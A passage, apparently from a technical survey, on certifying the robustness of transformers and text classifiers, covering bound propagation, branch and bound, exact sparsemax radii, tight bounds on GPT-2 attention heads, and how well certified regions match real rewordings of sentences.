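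Huang and colleagues start the blend's search very close to CROWN-BaF's planes, which avoids o-BuFFeT's slow start. They report certifying 85% of the instances that existing methods could not certify, and producing tighter output ranges, with an advantage that grows with depth. The 85% is a share of the baseline's failures, so it depends on which radii they tested. If the radii were just larger than the baseline could certify, even a modest improvement would certify most of those instances.

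Their baseline uses the 2020 product planes with backward propagation throughout, and they describe DeepT as faster than this baseline but no better at certifying. This qualifies DeepT's large advantage over CROWN-BaF, which propagates bounds forward through attention to save time.

### Splitting ranges with GenBaB

Even the best plane leaves a gap, which branch and bound reduces by splitting the problem. The verifier first computes an ordinary bound. If that bound doesn't certify the property, the verifier divides the range of one neuron in two and bounds each half with tighter relaxations. Certifying both halves certifies the original problem, and any half that still fails can be split again.

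In the example with $x=2+t$ and $y=3-t$, the best blend gave an upper bound of 7. Splitting the range of $x$ at 2, while leaving the range of $y$ at $[2,4]$, lowers this bound to 6.67. For $x$ in $[1,2]$, the plane $U_2$ becomes $2x+2y-4$, which equals 6 because $x+y=5$. For $x$ in $[2,3]$, the planes are $U_1=6+2t$ and $U_2=7-t$, and the blend with $\alpha=2/3$ is constant at 6.67. Further splits would bring the bound closer to the true maximum of 6.25.

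This method works best on ReLUs, because a ReLU split at zero is linear in each half and needs no relaxation. Products and exponentials stay nonlinear however narrow their ranges are, so most earlier branch-and-bound verifiers split only ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduces GenBaB, which can split the input of any nonlinear operation.

GenBaB calculates in advance which split point gives the tightest relaxations for each possible range and stores the results in a table, because the midpoint is often a poor choice for a curved function. This calculation is done once per network and took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer.

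GenBaB must also decide which neuron to split. Computing the new margin for every candidate would take too long, so it estimates the margin instead. During the first run, before any splits, it saves linear bounds on each candidate neuron in terms of the input. For each possible split, it updates only the relaxations that directly use that neuron, then substitutes the saved bounds instead of propagating back through the remaining layers to the input.

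The transformer experiments used small vision transformers that classify colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with each pixel changing by at most 1/255. The networks had one or two layers and three or six attention heads, and were trained on attacked images. Their operations include squares and square roots, so they apparently kept the scaling step of layer normalisation that most of the text experiments removed. The researchers discarded images that plain CROWN could certify and images on which an attack succeeded, then allowed five minutes for each remaining image.

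| Layers, heads | Images left | DeepT | Tuned bounds, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

The selection removed the easy images, which makes the methods without splitting look weaker than they are. Splitting still has a large effect. Across the four networks, tuned bounds alone certified 22 of 300 images, while GenBaB, which adds splitting, certified 242.

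Almost all of this gain comes from the feed-forward layers. Splitting only ReLUs already certified 235 images, and also splitting the inputs of products, exponentials and divisions added just seven. Gains were also small on two LSTMs for the same photographs, which contain products but no ReLUs. GenBaB raised the number of certified images from 16 to 20 on one and from 9 to 14 on the other, out of 100 each. The method works far better on some functions of one variable. On a small network built from sine functions, it raised the number of certified images from 4 to 60.

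One explanation is the structure of attention. In a 20-word sentence, each coordinate of a query vector takes part in 20 of a head's 25,600 score products. Splitting its range at the midpoint halves the largest possible gap in those 20 products and leaves the others unchanged. To halve the gap in all 25,600, the verifier would have to split all 1,280 query coordinates, and trying every combination of halves would create $2^{1280}$ subproblems.

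Larger networks are harder to verify even when they have a single attention layer. The GenBaB experiments included the three networks for classifying digits on which Wei and colleagues had tested their softmax bounds, with pixel changes of up to 0.02. On the medium network, GenBaB certified 455 of the 479 images on which an attack had failed, compared with 358 for the softmax bounds. On the largest, it certified 232 of 482, compared with 206, and left more than half undecided. None of the experiments used text, and the deepest transformer had two layers.

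### Exact radii with sparsemax

Liao and colleagues avoid relaxing attention altogether, at the price of changing the network. They replace the softmax with *sparsemax*, which also turns scores into weights that add up to 1 but can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$a_i=\max(s_i-\tau,\,0),$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For the scores 1, 0.6 and $-0.5$, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

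As long as the same positions have positive weights, sparsemax is a linear function of the scores. An optimisation problem can therefore describe it exactly, using yes-or-no variables to record how the positions rank by score and which ones receive any weight. The products in attention remain as quadratic equations, so the result is a *mixed-integer quadratically constrained programme*. A commercial solver, Gurobi, searches it for the closest input that the network misclassifies, and the distance to this input is the network's true safe radius.

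The application was a lane departure warning system for cars. The network predicts whether the car will leave its lane, and on which side, from one second of driving data, split into ten time steps with 14 measurements each. A one-layer transformer reached 98.3% accuracy with sparsemax and 98.0% with softmax, so replacing softmax did not reduce accuracy on this task. Both versions used layer normalisation without dividing by the standard deviation.

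Although only the last of the ten time steps could change, the programme had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. In its plain form, it ran for an average of 39 minutes on five examples, and at least two of these reached the one-hour limit without a final answer.

Two techniques made it about ten times faster. One computes an interval for each attention weight before the search begins, and this interval is usually about a tenth as wide as the full range from 0 to 1. The other searches for misclassified inputs in steps of increasing distance, first up to 0.01, then from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. If time runs out, every completed step still gives a certified radius. Together, the two techniques reduced the average time to under four minutes and the slowest case to about 11 minutes.

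Exact radii allow a fair comparison between different kinds of network because they do not depend on how hard each network is to bound. Liao and colleagues compared their transformers with networks of similar size in which ordinary layers replaced attention. They trained five of each and tested every network on 20 examples. The simpler networks proved safe up to a radius of 0.01 in all 100 tests, but the transformers did so in only 69 of 100. On this task, the transformers were more accurate and less robust. Exact radii could also show how far linear bounds fall short of the true radius on the same network, but Liao and colleagues did not run that comparison.

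The networks had about 1,600 neurons. To encode sparsemax, sorting a row of $n$ scores takes $n^2$ binary variables, and each head has $n$ rows, so the number of variables per head grows as $n^3$. With ten time steps and two heads, that makes 2,000 variables, most of the total. With a 32-token review and eight heads, sorting alone would need about 262,000 variables per layer. The answer would also hold only for a network trained with sparsemax, and existing language models use softmax.

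## How loose the bounds are on GPT-2's attention heads

Studying one attention head at a time makes it possible to get exact answers for a softmax network. Ataei did this for GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and measured how far the CROWN and α-CROWN bounds are from the true worst case.

Without an exact answer, researchers can only place the true value between a bound and the result of an attack. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) does this for CROWN's certified radii on a softmax transformer. CROWN's radius was exact on a small ReLU network, where an exact solver was available to check it, but that result does not carry over to softmax.

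### One head and one number

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. A head reads one vector per token, after layer normalisation. It has a query position $i$ and attends to that position and all earlier ones. Ataei keeps the head's weights fixed, lets each normalised vector $z_j$ vary in its own set, and reads the output along one chosen direction $c$:

$$\varphi(z)=\sum_j a_j(z)\,h_j(z_j).$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight and $h_j$ is the component along $c$ of what the head writes when it reads token $j$. The direction $c$ might be one that favours one next word over another. A bound is any number that $\varphi$ provably never exceeds, and its *gap* is how far it lies above the true maximum of $\varphi$.

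Such a bound is not a certificate for GPT-2, because it covers only the head. The perturbation starts immediately before the head, and the bound does not identify which changes to a text could produce it. The bound also does not extend through the later layers to the predicted word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* does address GPT-2's next-word prediction, over all 50,257 entries of its vocabulary, but its bound is weaker than a proof because part of it is an empirical estimate multiplied by a safety factor of 2.

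### When the exact worst case is easy to find

If the query vector is fixed, each score depends on only one varying vector. The output is a ratio of two sums, and it can exceed a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)>0$$

for some permitted input. Each term can be maximised separately, because no two terms share a varying vector.

Suppose the head attends to its own fixed token, which has score 0 and value 0, and to two words with two options each. The table shows the terms for two choices of $\lambda$.

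| Token | Score, value | Term for $\lambda=0.8$ | Term for $\lambda=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | 0, 0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| First word, option 1 | 0, 2 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| First word, option 2 | 1, 1.5 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Second word, option 1 | 0, −1 | −1.80 | −1.90 |
| Second word, option 2 | 1, 0.5 | −0.82 | −1.09 |
| Largest possible total | | 0.29 | −0.36 |

The output can therefore exceed 0.8 but not 0.9. Repeating the test with values in between narrows the maximum down to 0.845. With 20 words and five options for each, there are 95 trillion possible sentences, but each test compares at most 100 numbers. If the query word also has substitutes, the problem must be solved once for each of them. The method also works for balls, where the possible score-value pairs fill an ellipse.

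Lists of synonyms are thus easy to handle for a single head, but only in the first layer. In later layers, attention has already mixed the words, so the options no longer form short, independent lists.

### When it is hard

When the query varies along with the keys, each score is a product of two varying vectors. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is then NP-hard if the vectors vary within boxes, even with only two tokens.

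The proof encodes the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. One can choose a matrix $Q$ so that the largest value of $u^\top Q u'$, with all coordinates of $u$ and $u'$ between $-1$ and $1$, gives the size of the maximum cut. If the query contains $u$ and the key contains $u'$, this product becomes an attention score. The attention weight rises with the score, so any method that finds the head's worst case could also solve the maximum cut problem.

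The values $h_j$ are constants in this construction, so the difficulty comes entirely from the product of query and key. The softmax is easy because, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi showed, sorting is enough to find the exact minimum over a score box.

Approximation can be just as hard. Ataei considers heads with two tokens, each confined to a box, where the tokens' mutual score ranges over an interval whose length is between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound the output of every such head to within 1/200 of the output's range. Both results are for worst-case heads and depend on the use of boxes. The complexity for balls, which Ataei used on GPT-2, is still open in general.

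### What second-order accuracy means

A bound that takes little compute treats the attention weights and the values as if they could vary independently. Suppose a head has two tokens, the first with score $0.5t$ and value $1-2t$, and the second with score 0 and value 0. For $t$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the first token's largest weight is 0.5125 and its largest value is 1.2, so the bound on the head's output is their product, 0.615. The true maximum is 0.585, because the weight is largest at $t=0.1$ and the value is largest at $t=-0.1$.

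This gap of 0.030 is 17% of the range over which the output can move. Halving the radius reduces the gap to 0.014, but it also halves the output's range, so the gap is still 16% of that range. The bound is *first order*, meaning that its gap shrinks in proportion to the radius. No bound that uses only the score intervals and the ranges of the values can be better than first order on heads like this one.

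The gap of a *second-order* bound shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius divides the gap by four and halves it as a share of the output's range. The bound is therefore almost exact for very small perturbations.

### The moment relaxation

Ataei obtains a second-order bound by optimising over the whole head at once:

1. Compute an interval for every score, and from these an interval for every attention weight.
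2. List the unknowns, which are the movements of the token vectors and the attention weights. Introduce a new variable for the product of each pair of unknowns. The scores and the output $\varphi$ are then linear in the variables.
3. Restrict the new variables to values that products could plausibly take. The square of any weighted sum of the unknowns and a constant must be nonnegative. This is a condition on the table of all products, and mathematicians call a table that satisfies it *positive semidefinite*.
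4. Write each attention weight as $a_j=e^{t_j}$, where $t_j$ is the score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Impose $a_j\ge e^{t_j}$ exactly, using a convex set called the exponential cone, and bound $a_j$ from above by a chord. Require the weights to add up to 1.
5. Maximise $\varphi$ under these constraints, together with some further conditions on the products. Every real input satisfies all of them, so the maximum is an upper bound.

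The earlier example with $x=2+t$ and $y=3-t$ shows why the third step helps. The product is $6+t-t^2$, and replacing $t^2$ with a new variable $T$ gives $6+t-T$. The condition on squares requires $T\ge t^2$, so the upper bound is the maximum of $6+t-t^2$, which is 6.25. This bound is exact, whereas CROWN-BaF's plane gave 10 and the best blend of planes gave 7.

In a head with many tokens, the relaxation is usually not exact. One source of error is the chord in the fourth step. On a narrow interval of width $w$, its largest distance from the exponential is about $w^2/8$ times the height of the curve. The width is proportional to the radius, so this error is second order in the radius. Ataei proves that the other errors are too. On some heads, the gap of this relaxation shrinks only with the square of the radius, so a better proof could not improve the order.

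The solver works with rounded numbers and can return a value slightly below the true maximum, which would make the bound false. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, this happened in 230 of 60,154 optimisation problems. For GPT-2, Ataei therefore computed a separate bound that holds even if the solver stops early, and added an allowance for rounding. The allowance is generous, but it has not been formally proven to cover the computer's rounding errors.

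### Adding up worst cases that cannot occur together

Linear bound propagation replaces each operation separately with linear bounds and adds up the results. Suppose a network computes $x_1^2+x_2^2$, where $(x_1,x_2)$ lies in a disc of radius $\rho$ around the origin. Each term has a maximum of $\rho^2$, but the first reaches it at $(\rho,0)$ and the second at $(0,\rho)$, where the other term is zero. Adding the separate maxima gives a bound of $2\rho^2$, although the sum never exceeds $\rho^2$.

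A line above $x_1^2$ on the interval from $-\rho$ to $\rho$ must have height at least $\rho^2$ at both ends, and therefore also in the middle. The same is true of a line above $x_2^2$. At the centre of the disc, the two lines add up to at least $2\rho^2$, although the function is zero there. Tuning the slopes, as α-CROWN does, cannot remove this excess, because each line has height at least $\rho^2$ in the middle whatever its slope.

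The excess grows with the number of terms. GPT-2 small computes the variance in layer normalisation over 768 coordinates. Ataei calculates that bounding the squares separately overestimates the second-order part of this variance by a factor of 767 when the vector moves in a ball.

An earlier result on ReLU networks has a similar form. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 processor-years to compute the best bounds that a broad family of relaxations allows. These bounds only slightly narrowed the gap between fast verifiers and attacks. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) surpassed that limit with a tighter single-neuron relaxation from outside the family. Ataei's argument likewise applies only to methods that enclose each operation between linear functions over a box of its inputs.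 *SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds information from semidefinite relaxations to bound propagation for $\ell_2$ balls. For a network with one neuron and $n$ inputs, this can tighten the bound by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

The argument also concerns only the part of a function that remains after subtracting its linear approximation at the original input. A head's output also has a linear part, which linear bounds can follow well. Ataei therefore offers the argument as an interpretation of the single-head results and tests it directly on larger parts of the model.

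### Measurements on 144 heads

The experiments covered every head of GPT-2 small on five plain sentences of 19 to 22 tokens. Each normalised vector could move within an $\ell_2$ ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the vector's length, and $c$ was the direction of the head's original output. The comparison with CROWN used the fifth token as the query, so each head attended to five tokens. Ataei ran CROWN and α-CROWN from auto_LiRPA with the default options, which include the log-sum-exp bounds on the softmax.

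The table gives the median gap as a percentage of the range over which the output can move. Each row covers 720 cases, one for each pair of head and sentence. The last column gives the median of the ratios for individual cases.

| Query | Radius (% of vector length) | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic bound | CROWN ÷ conic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 4.4 |
| fixed | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
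| fixed | 1 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| fixed | 2 | 25.5 | 19.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| varying | 0.1 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.93 | 7.8 |
| varying | 0.2 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| varying | 0.5 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| varying | 1 | 217 | 172 | 9.8 | 22.2 |

The conic bound was tighter in all 5,760 cases and at least twice as tight in 96% of them. For α-CROWN, the median ratio was about 4 with a fixed query and rose from 6.7 to 17.5 with a varying one. Longer tuning did not help on the one sentence where Ataei tested it, as the median ratio changed by less than 0.1% between 20 and 500 steps.

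CROWN's gaps also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, so its error is larger but shrinks at about the same rate. Its bound can distinguish a sensitive head from a stable one when the query is fixed and the radius is 0.2%. With a varying query and a radius of 1%, its typical error is more than twice the output's whole range, so a large bound is little evidence that the head is sensitive.

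Ataei measured the gaps against the exact worst case when the query was fixed, and against the highest output found by a search from many starting points when the query varied. If the true maximum for a varying query is higher, the gaps in the table are too large for all three methods, and the conic bound's advantage is greater than the table shows. The search seems reliable because it found the exact maximum to within a tiny tolerance in every fixed-query case with five tokens.

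The conic bound takes far longer to compute than CROWN or α-CROWN. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, while the conic bound took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. With a varying query, the median rose to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen. At that rate, bounding all 144 heads for one query position in a 13-token text would take about 15 hours. Ataei proposes a smaller relaxation whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

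Even the conic bound works best for very small perturbations, because GPT-2's attention scores respond strongly to changes in the normalised vectors. At a radius of 1%, the computed range for at least one attention weight in a typical head spans a factor of about 14. Over the cases with five, nine and thirteen tokens, the median gap at this radius was 13.5% of the output's range, and only 37% of cases had a gap of 10% or less. For one sentence and five tokens, splitting the score ranges, with up to 24 solves per head, reduced the median gap at the same radius from 8.7% to 2.0%.

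Ataei's paper is a recent single-author preprint that appears to have no published reply or independent replication. The code and the exact worst cases are public, so the fixed-query results should be easy to check. The comparison with linear bounds covers only five tokens and one direction per head, and leaves out DeepT, BuFFeT and branch and bound.

### From a head to a block

Ataei also tested whole GPT-2 blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The test perturbed one token at a block's input and subtracted the block's linear approximation, to see how far the remainder could push a head in the next block along the direction to which that head is most sensitive. It covered 132 cases from four pairs of neighbouring blocks, with radii of 0.05% to 0.2% of the vector's length.

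If each term is bounded by its own worst case, linear bounds should overestimate this remainder by a median factor of 140, with a range of 33 to 722. A factor of about 11 comes from terms that peak at different inputs, as in the example with two squares. Most of the rest arises because terms of opposite sign do not cancel when each is bounded separately. At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times as large as the predicted sum of separate worst cases, and it was loosest in almost exactly the cases where the predicted factor was highest.

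These factors apply only to the remainder. For small perturbations, the linear part of a block accounts for most of the change in its output, so a bound on the whole output would be much tighter in relative terms. The remainder matters more as the perturbation grows, and any method that follows a perturbation through several blocks has to bound the remainder in each one.

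## What a certified region contains in terms of real sentences

Even a verifier with exact bounds would prove only that the prediction stays the same on the perturbation set it receives. How much the proof implies about language depends on which sentences that set contains.

### Balls with no other words, and balls with the wrong ones

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (*The King is Naked*, 2021) argue that embedding balls are a poor model of changes to text because almost none of the vectors in them correspond to words. If a ball is small enough, the original word is the only one inside. The certificate then covers only one real sentence, the original, and running the network on it once would have given its label.

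A larger ball contains other words, but not necessarily suitable substitutes. Many embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. If a ball around "good" contains "bad", a sound certificate proves that the classifier gives "the movie was good" and "the movie was bad" the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

Points that correspond to no word can also prevent certification of a region in which every real word is harmless. Suppose the nearest harmful word is at distance 1.0, but the classifier's decision changes at one of these points, at distance 0.3. No sound method can certify a ball of radius larger than 0.3, although every real replacement closer than 1.0 is harmless.

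Single-word replacements also leave out most paraphrases. A classifier can correctly classify every allowed replacement in "the movie was good" and still misread "an enjoyable thriller". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether training with interval bound propagation (IBP) on small balls helps with harder language. On template sentences with a negation, fully connected networks trained normally on SST-2 were right 40.3% of the time, compared with 38.5% and 42.5% after IBP training with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.001 and 0.01. Convolutional networks improved from 37.5% to 49.5% and 47.2%, which is still no better than guessing between two classes. These balls were tiny compared with the embedding space, whose diameter was about 3.17, so there was little reason to expect the training to teach a network about negation.

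### How many listed synonyms are synonyms

Synonym substitution sets avoid embeddings that match no real word, but their value depends on the quality of the synonym lists. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from the lexical database WordNet. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the word as used in the sentence, while another 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense of the word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" preserves the meaning, while "urge" belongs to another sense of "recommend".

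Lists of nearest neighbours contained even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours of each attacked word in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The remaining 27.22 were none of these.

These figures describe attacks. The lists used for certificates, such as Jia and colleagues' short, filtered ones, are usually stricter. WordNet is also a strict standard, and nobody judged by hand whether some of the 27 other words would have been acceptable. But a distance limit alone is a weak filter. Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity in the vector space separates synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong sense, and it scored 0.627, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

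A certificate still covers all the real synonyms on a list that includes an unsuitable substitute, but the substitute makes the certificate harder to obtain. Certified training may also give up accuracy to withstand replacements that no careful writer would make. A substitute that reverses the meaning causes the same problem as having "bad" in a ball around "good". No certificate, including DeepT's certificates against synonym attacks, covers a synonym that is missing from the list.

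### Regions drawn around reworded sentences

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar et al., 2024) builds regions from rewordings of whole sentences. A pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a single vector, and a small classifier labels that vector. The encoder stays fixed, or *frozen*, and the verifier analyzes only the classifier. In the main experiments, the classifier has no attention and only about 4,200 parameters, with 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 2 outputs.

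In both tasks, failing to recognise a question could do harm. R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 queries, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The medical dataset contains 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 others, and the classifier must recognise the medical ones so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice.

A program generates variants of each sentence in the critical class by inserting, deleting or swapping letters, repeating or reordering words, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. The region is the smallest box that contains the vectors of the sentence and its variants. Before drawing the boxes, the researchers rotate the coordinates to match the directions in which the data vary most, which makes the boxes smaller. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) introduced their Python library, which prepares the data and networks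 and passes them to the verifiers ERAN and Marabou.

Casadio and colleagues compared these boxes with cubes, which are $\ell_\infty$ balls around the sentence vector. They measured the percentage of regions that ERAN certified and the percentage of newly generated rewordings whose vectors fell inside any region. The variant boxes use word changes for R-U-A-Robot and rephrasings by the language model Polyjuice for the medical queries.

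| Region | R-U-A-Robot: certified | R-U-A-Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: certified | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, $\epsilon=0.005$ | 88.7 | 2.0 | 97.9 | 0.1 |
| Cube, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 0.0 | 38.5 | 5.0 | 28.5 |
| Box around variants | 1.8 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| One box for the whole class | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 37.1 |

A high certified share can be misleading. ERAN certified almost all of the small cubes on the medical queries, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. It could certify few of the larger cubes, which contain many more rewordings.

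A region's shape matters as well as its size. On R-U-A-Robot, the boxes around word changes contain more rewordings than the larger cubes, though their average volume is about the same. Marabou, a complete verifier descended from Reluplex, certified 11.7% of the boxes and 1.8% of the cubes. Adversarial training inside the boxes raised the share of boxes certified to 45.1%. For the medical boxes, the share rose from 61.6% to 82.2%. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both cases.

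The coverage figures of 47.7% and 28.7% count all boxes, including those that no verifier certified. The share of new rewordings inside certified boxes is therefore probably lower. The rewordings also come from the same kinds of random change that produced the boxes, so they are weak evidence about how users would phrase a question, or about an attacker who searches for a phrasing outside the boxes.

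### Errors that come from rewording and embedding

In a second experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only certified boxes. They generated up to 16 variants per sentence by changing letters, changing words and rephrasing with the chatbot Vicuna. With the best encoder and training, Marabou certified 21.9% of the R-U-A-Robot boxes, which contained 21.7% of the variants, and 73.5% of the medical boxes, which contained 70.6%.

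The variants in this test appear to be the same sentences used to build the boxes, since the counts match. A box contains the variants it was built from, so certifying 70% of the boxes covers about 70% of those variants, which is why the two pairs of figures are close. The result therefore gives little evidence about unseen paraphrases.

The encoder can also place a sentence from the wrong class inside a box. Casadio and colleagues call this an *embedding error* and tested for it with variants of sentences from the other class. They found none in the medical boxes and errors in at most three of the 3,400 R-U-A-Robot boxes (0.09%). One misplaced sentence was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", which fell inside a box for questions about being a robot.

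That percentage understates the problem. The counts vary with the classifier even where the boxes are the same, so they evidently include only certified boxes. About 744 boxes were certified in the case with three errors, which makes the rate 0.4%. This is still low, but the test also misses rewordings of sentences from the right class that changed their meaning, because the program treats them as correct when it draws the box.

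Rephrasings that change a sentence's meaning are common. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", dropping the question of whether the user is talking to a machine. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings for each dataset. They judged that 78% and 70% of the R-U-A-Robot rephrasings kept the right label, and 88% and 74% of the medical ones. They often disagreed about which rephrasings had failed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

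The researchers therefore discarded rewordings whose vectors differed too much in direction from the original's. With the smallest encoder, this removed a third of Vicuna's rephrasings of R-U-A-Robot sentences and slightly raised the share of boxes certified. But the filter works only if a change in meaning shifts the vector's direction enough. Chiang and Lee found that another sentence encoder gave about the same similarity scores whether words were replaced with synonyms or antonyms.

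### What the frozen encoder leaves unproven

Let $E$ be the encoder, $N$ the classifier and $B$ a certified box. The proof establishes that

$$N(v)=c\quad\text{for every } v\in B.$$

A guarantee about a reworded sentence $s'$ also requires $E(s')\in B$. Running the encoder checks this for one sentence, but the certificate doesn't prove it for a whole class of changes, such as all single typos. Proving it would require bounds on the encoder's output over those changes. The smallest encoder in these experiments is a transformer with 22 million parameters, so this is the same problem that the verifiers in the earlier sections address, but on a much larger network.

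Checking sentences one at a time adds little protection, because once the encoder has computed a message's vector, running the classifier on it gives the label directly. A certificate is mainly useful for the guarantee it gives in advance, and that guarantee depends on knowing which future messages will fall inside the box.

Casadio and colleagues propose putting the classifier in front of a chatbot as a filter that sends questions such as "Are you a robot?" to a system with controlled answers. Their certificates guarantee that the filter misses no such question that falls inside a certified box. An unusually phrased question may fall outside every box, where the filter has only its ordinary accuracy.

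### Insertions, deletions and typos

A sentence encoder returns a vector of the same length for any text, so boxes in its output space can include variants with extra or missing words. Perturbation sets defined word by word exclude these variants because they fix the number of positions. Even the typo certificates of Huang and colleagues in 2019 covered only character substitutions.

The *Levenshtein distance* between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains why ordinary IBP cannot handle this distance. IBP needs a fixed number of inputs, and insertions and deletions change that number. Even replacements alone are a problem if they can occur anywhere, because the box at each position must then contain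 every character, so the boxes together contain every text of the same length.

Their method, LipsLev, instead limits how much one edit can change the margin. If $g_k(S)$ is the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival class $k$ on text $S$, the method looks for a number $G_k$ with

$$|g_k(S)-g_k(S')|\le G_k\,d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')$$

for all texts $S'$. The label then survives any number of edits smaller than $g_k(S)/G_k$ for every rival. A lead of 2.5 with $G_k=1$ certifies two edits. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network, because $G_k$ does not depend on the text.

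LipsLev covers convolutional networks that read characters, apply filters with ReLUs, add up the results over all positions and compute the class scores. The formula for $G_k$ multiplies one factor per layer:

$$G_k=\|w_y-w_k\|_r\;\prod_{i=1}^{l}M(\mathcal K^{(i)})\;M(E).$$

Here $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the final-layer weights of the two classes, measured in the dual of the norm used in the other layers. $M(\mathcal K^{(i)})$ is the sum of the norms of the filter weights in layer $i$, and $M(E)$ is either the length of the longest character vector or the greatest distance between two character vectors, whichever is larger. The formula is easy to verify for a network without filters, which only adds up character vectors. An insertion or deletion then changes the sum by one vector, and a replacement changes it by the difference between two.

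With filters, however, the printed formula can fail. Suppose a long text alternates between two characters with the values 1 and 0, and a single filter of width 12 has weights that alternate between $1$ and $-1$. The filter outputs 6 wherever it starts on a 1, and the ReLU turns its other outputs into 0. Inserting an extra 0 after one of the zeros in the middle replaces 11 windows, whose outputs add up to 30, with 12 windows whose outputs add up to 15. The total falls by 15, but the formula allows a change of at most 12.

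The formula fails here because an insertion shifts all later characters relative to the earlier ones, which changes every window that spans the gap. At width 10, the same example stays just within the bound, so the failure may not affect the networks in the experiments. But the formula alone does not guarantee their certificates.

With that reservation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues report verified accuracies on AG News of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. They trained the networks to keep $G_k$ small. Verification was at least four orders of magnitude faster than with existing methods.

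For one character edit, checking every possible version of the text is a realistic alternative to a proof. A text of 100 characters from an alphabet of 30 has at most 100 deletions, 2,900 replacements and 3,030 insertions. Running the classifier on all 6,030 versions gives an exact answer for any network, including a transformer. Two edits already allow around 18 million versions, so a proof that covers them all at once becomes more useful.

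Most transformers read *subword tokens*, which are common words or pieces of words. A one-letter typo can split a familiar word into several tokens, which shifts all later tokens to new positions and changes their position vectors. An embedding ball around the original tokens does not include such a change at any radius, because every point in it has the original number of tokens. LipsLev does not cover transformers either, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and the slope of a product $xy$ is unbounded unless the ranges of $x$ and $y$ are bounded.

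### What balls are still good for

The objections to balls concern what a certificate means for language, so researchers can still use certified radii to compare verifiers on the same network. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also acknowledge that a ball certificate covers the real words inside the ball, even though the ball also contains vectors that match no word.

Casadio and colleagues treat the choice of region, the training method and the verifier as separate parts that researchers can improve independently, so better regions can be checked with the same verifiers. They tested this on one medical classifier, using boxes around Polyjuice rephrasings.

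| Verifier | Region | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | box | 88.4 |
| Marabou | box | 82.2 |
| ERAN | box | 57.4 |
| CORA | zonotope | 55.7 |
| CORA | box | 29.1 |

The certified share of the same boxes ranged from 29.1% to 88.4% depending on the verifier. Replacing the boxes with zonotopes, which fit the rephrasings more closely, nearly doubled CORA's share. In practice, the choices of verifier and region shape are not fully independent, because the two best verifiers in the table do not accept zonotopes.

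The yearly verification competition uses this approach in safeNLP, a benchmark built from the same two datasets. It appears in both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Its regions come from reworded sentences, so they are more relevant to language than balls of arbitrary size. But the pipeline behind the benchmark verifies only the classifier above the encoder, so a high score is no evidence that a verifier can handle attention.

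## Why large pretrained models remain out of reach

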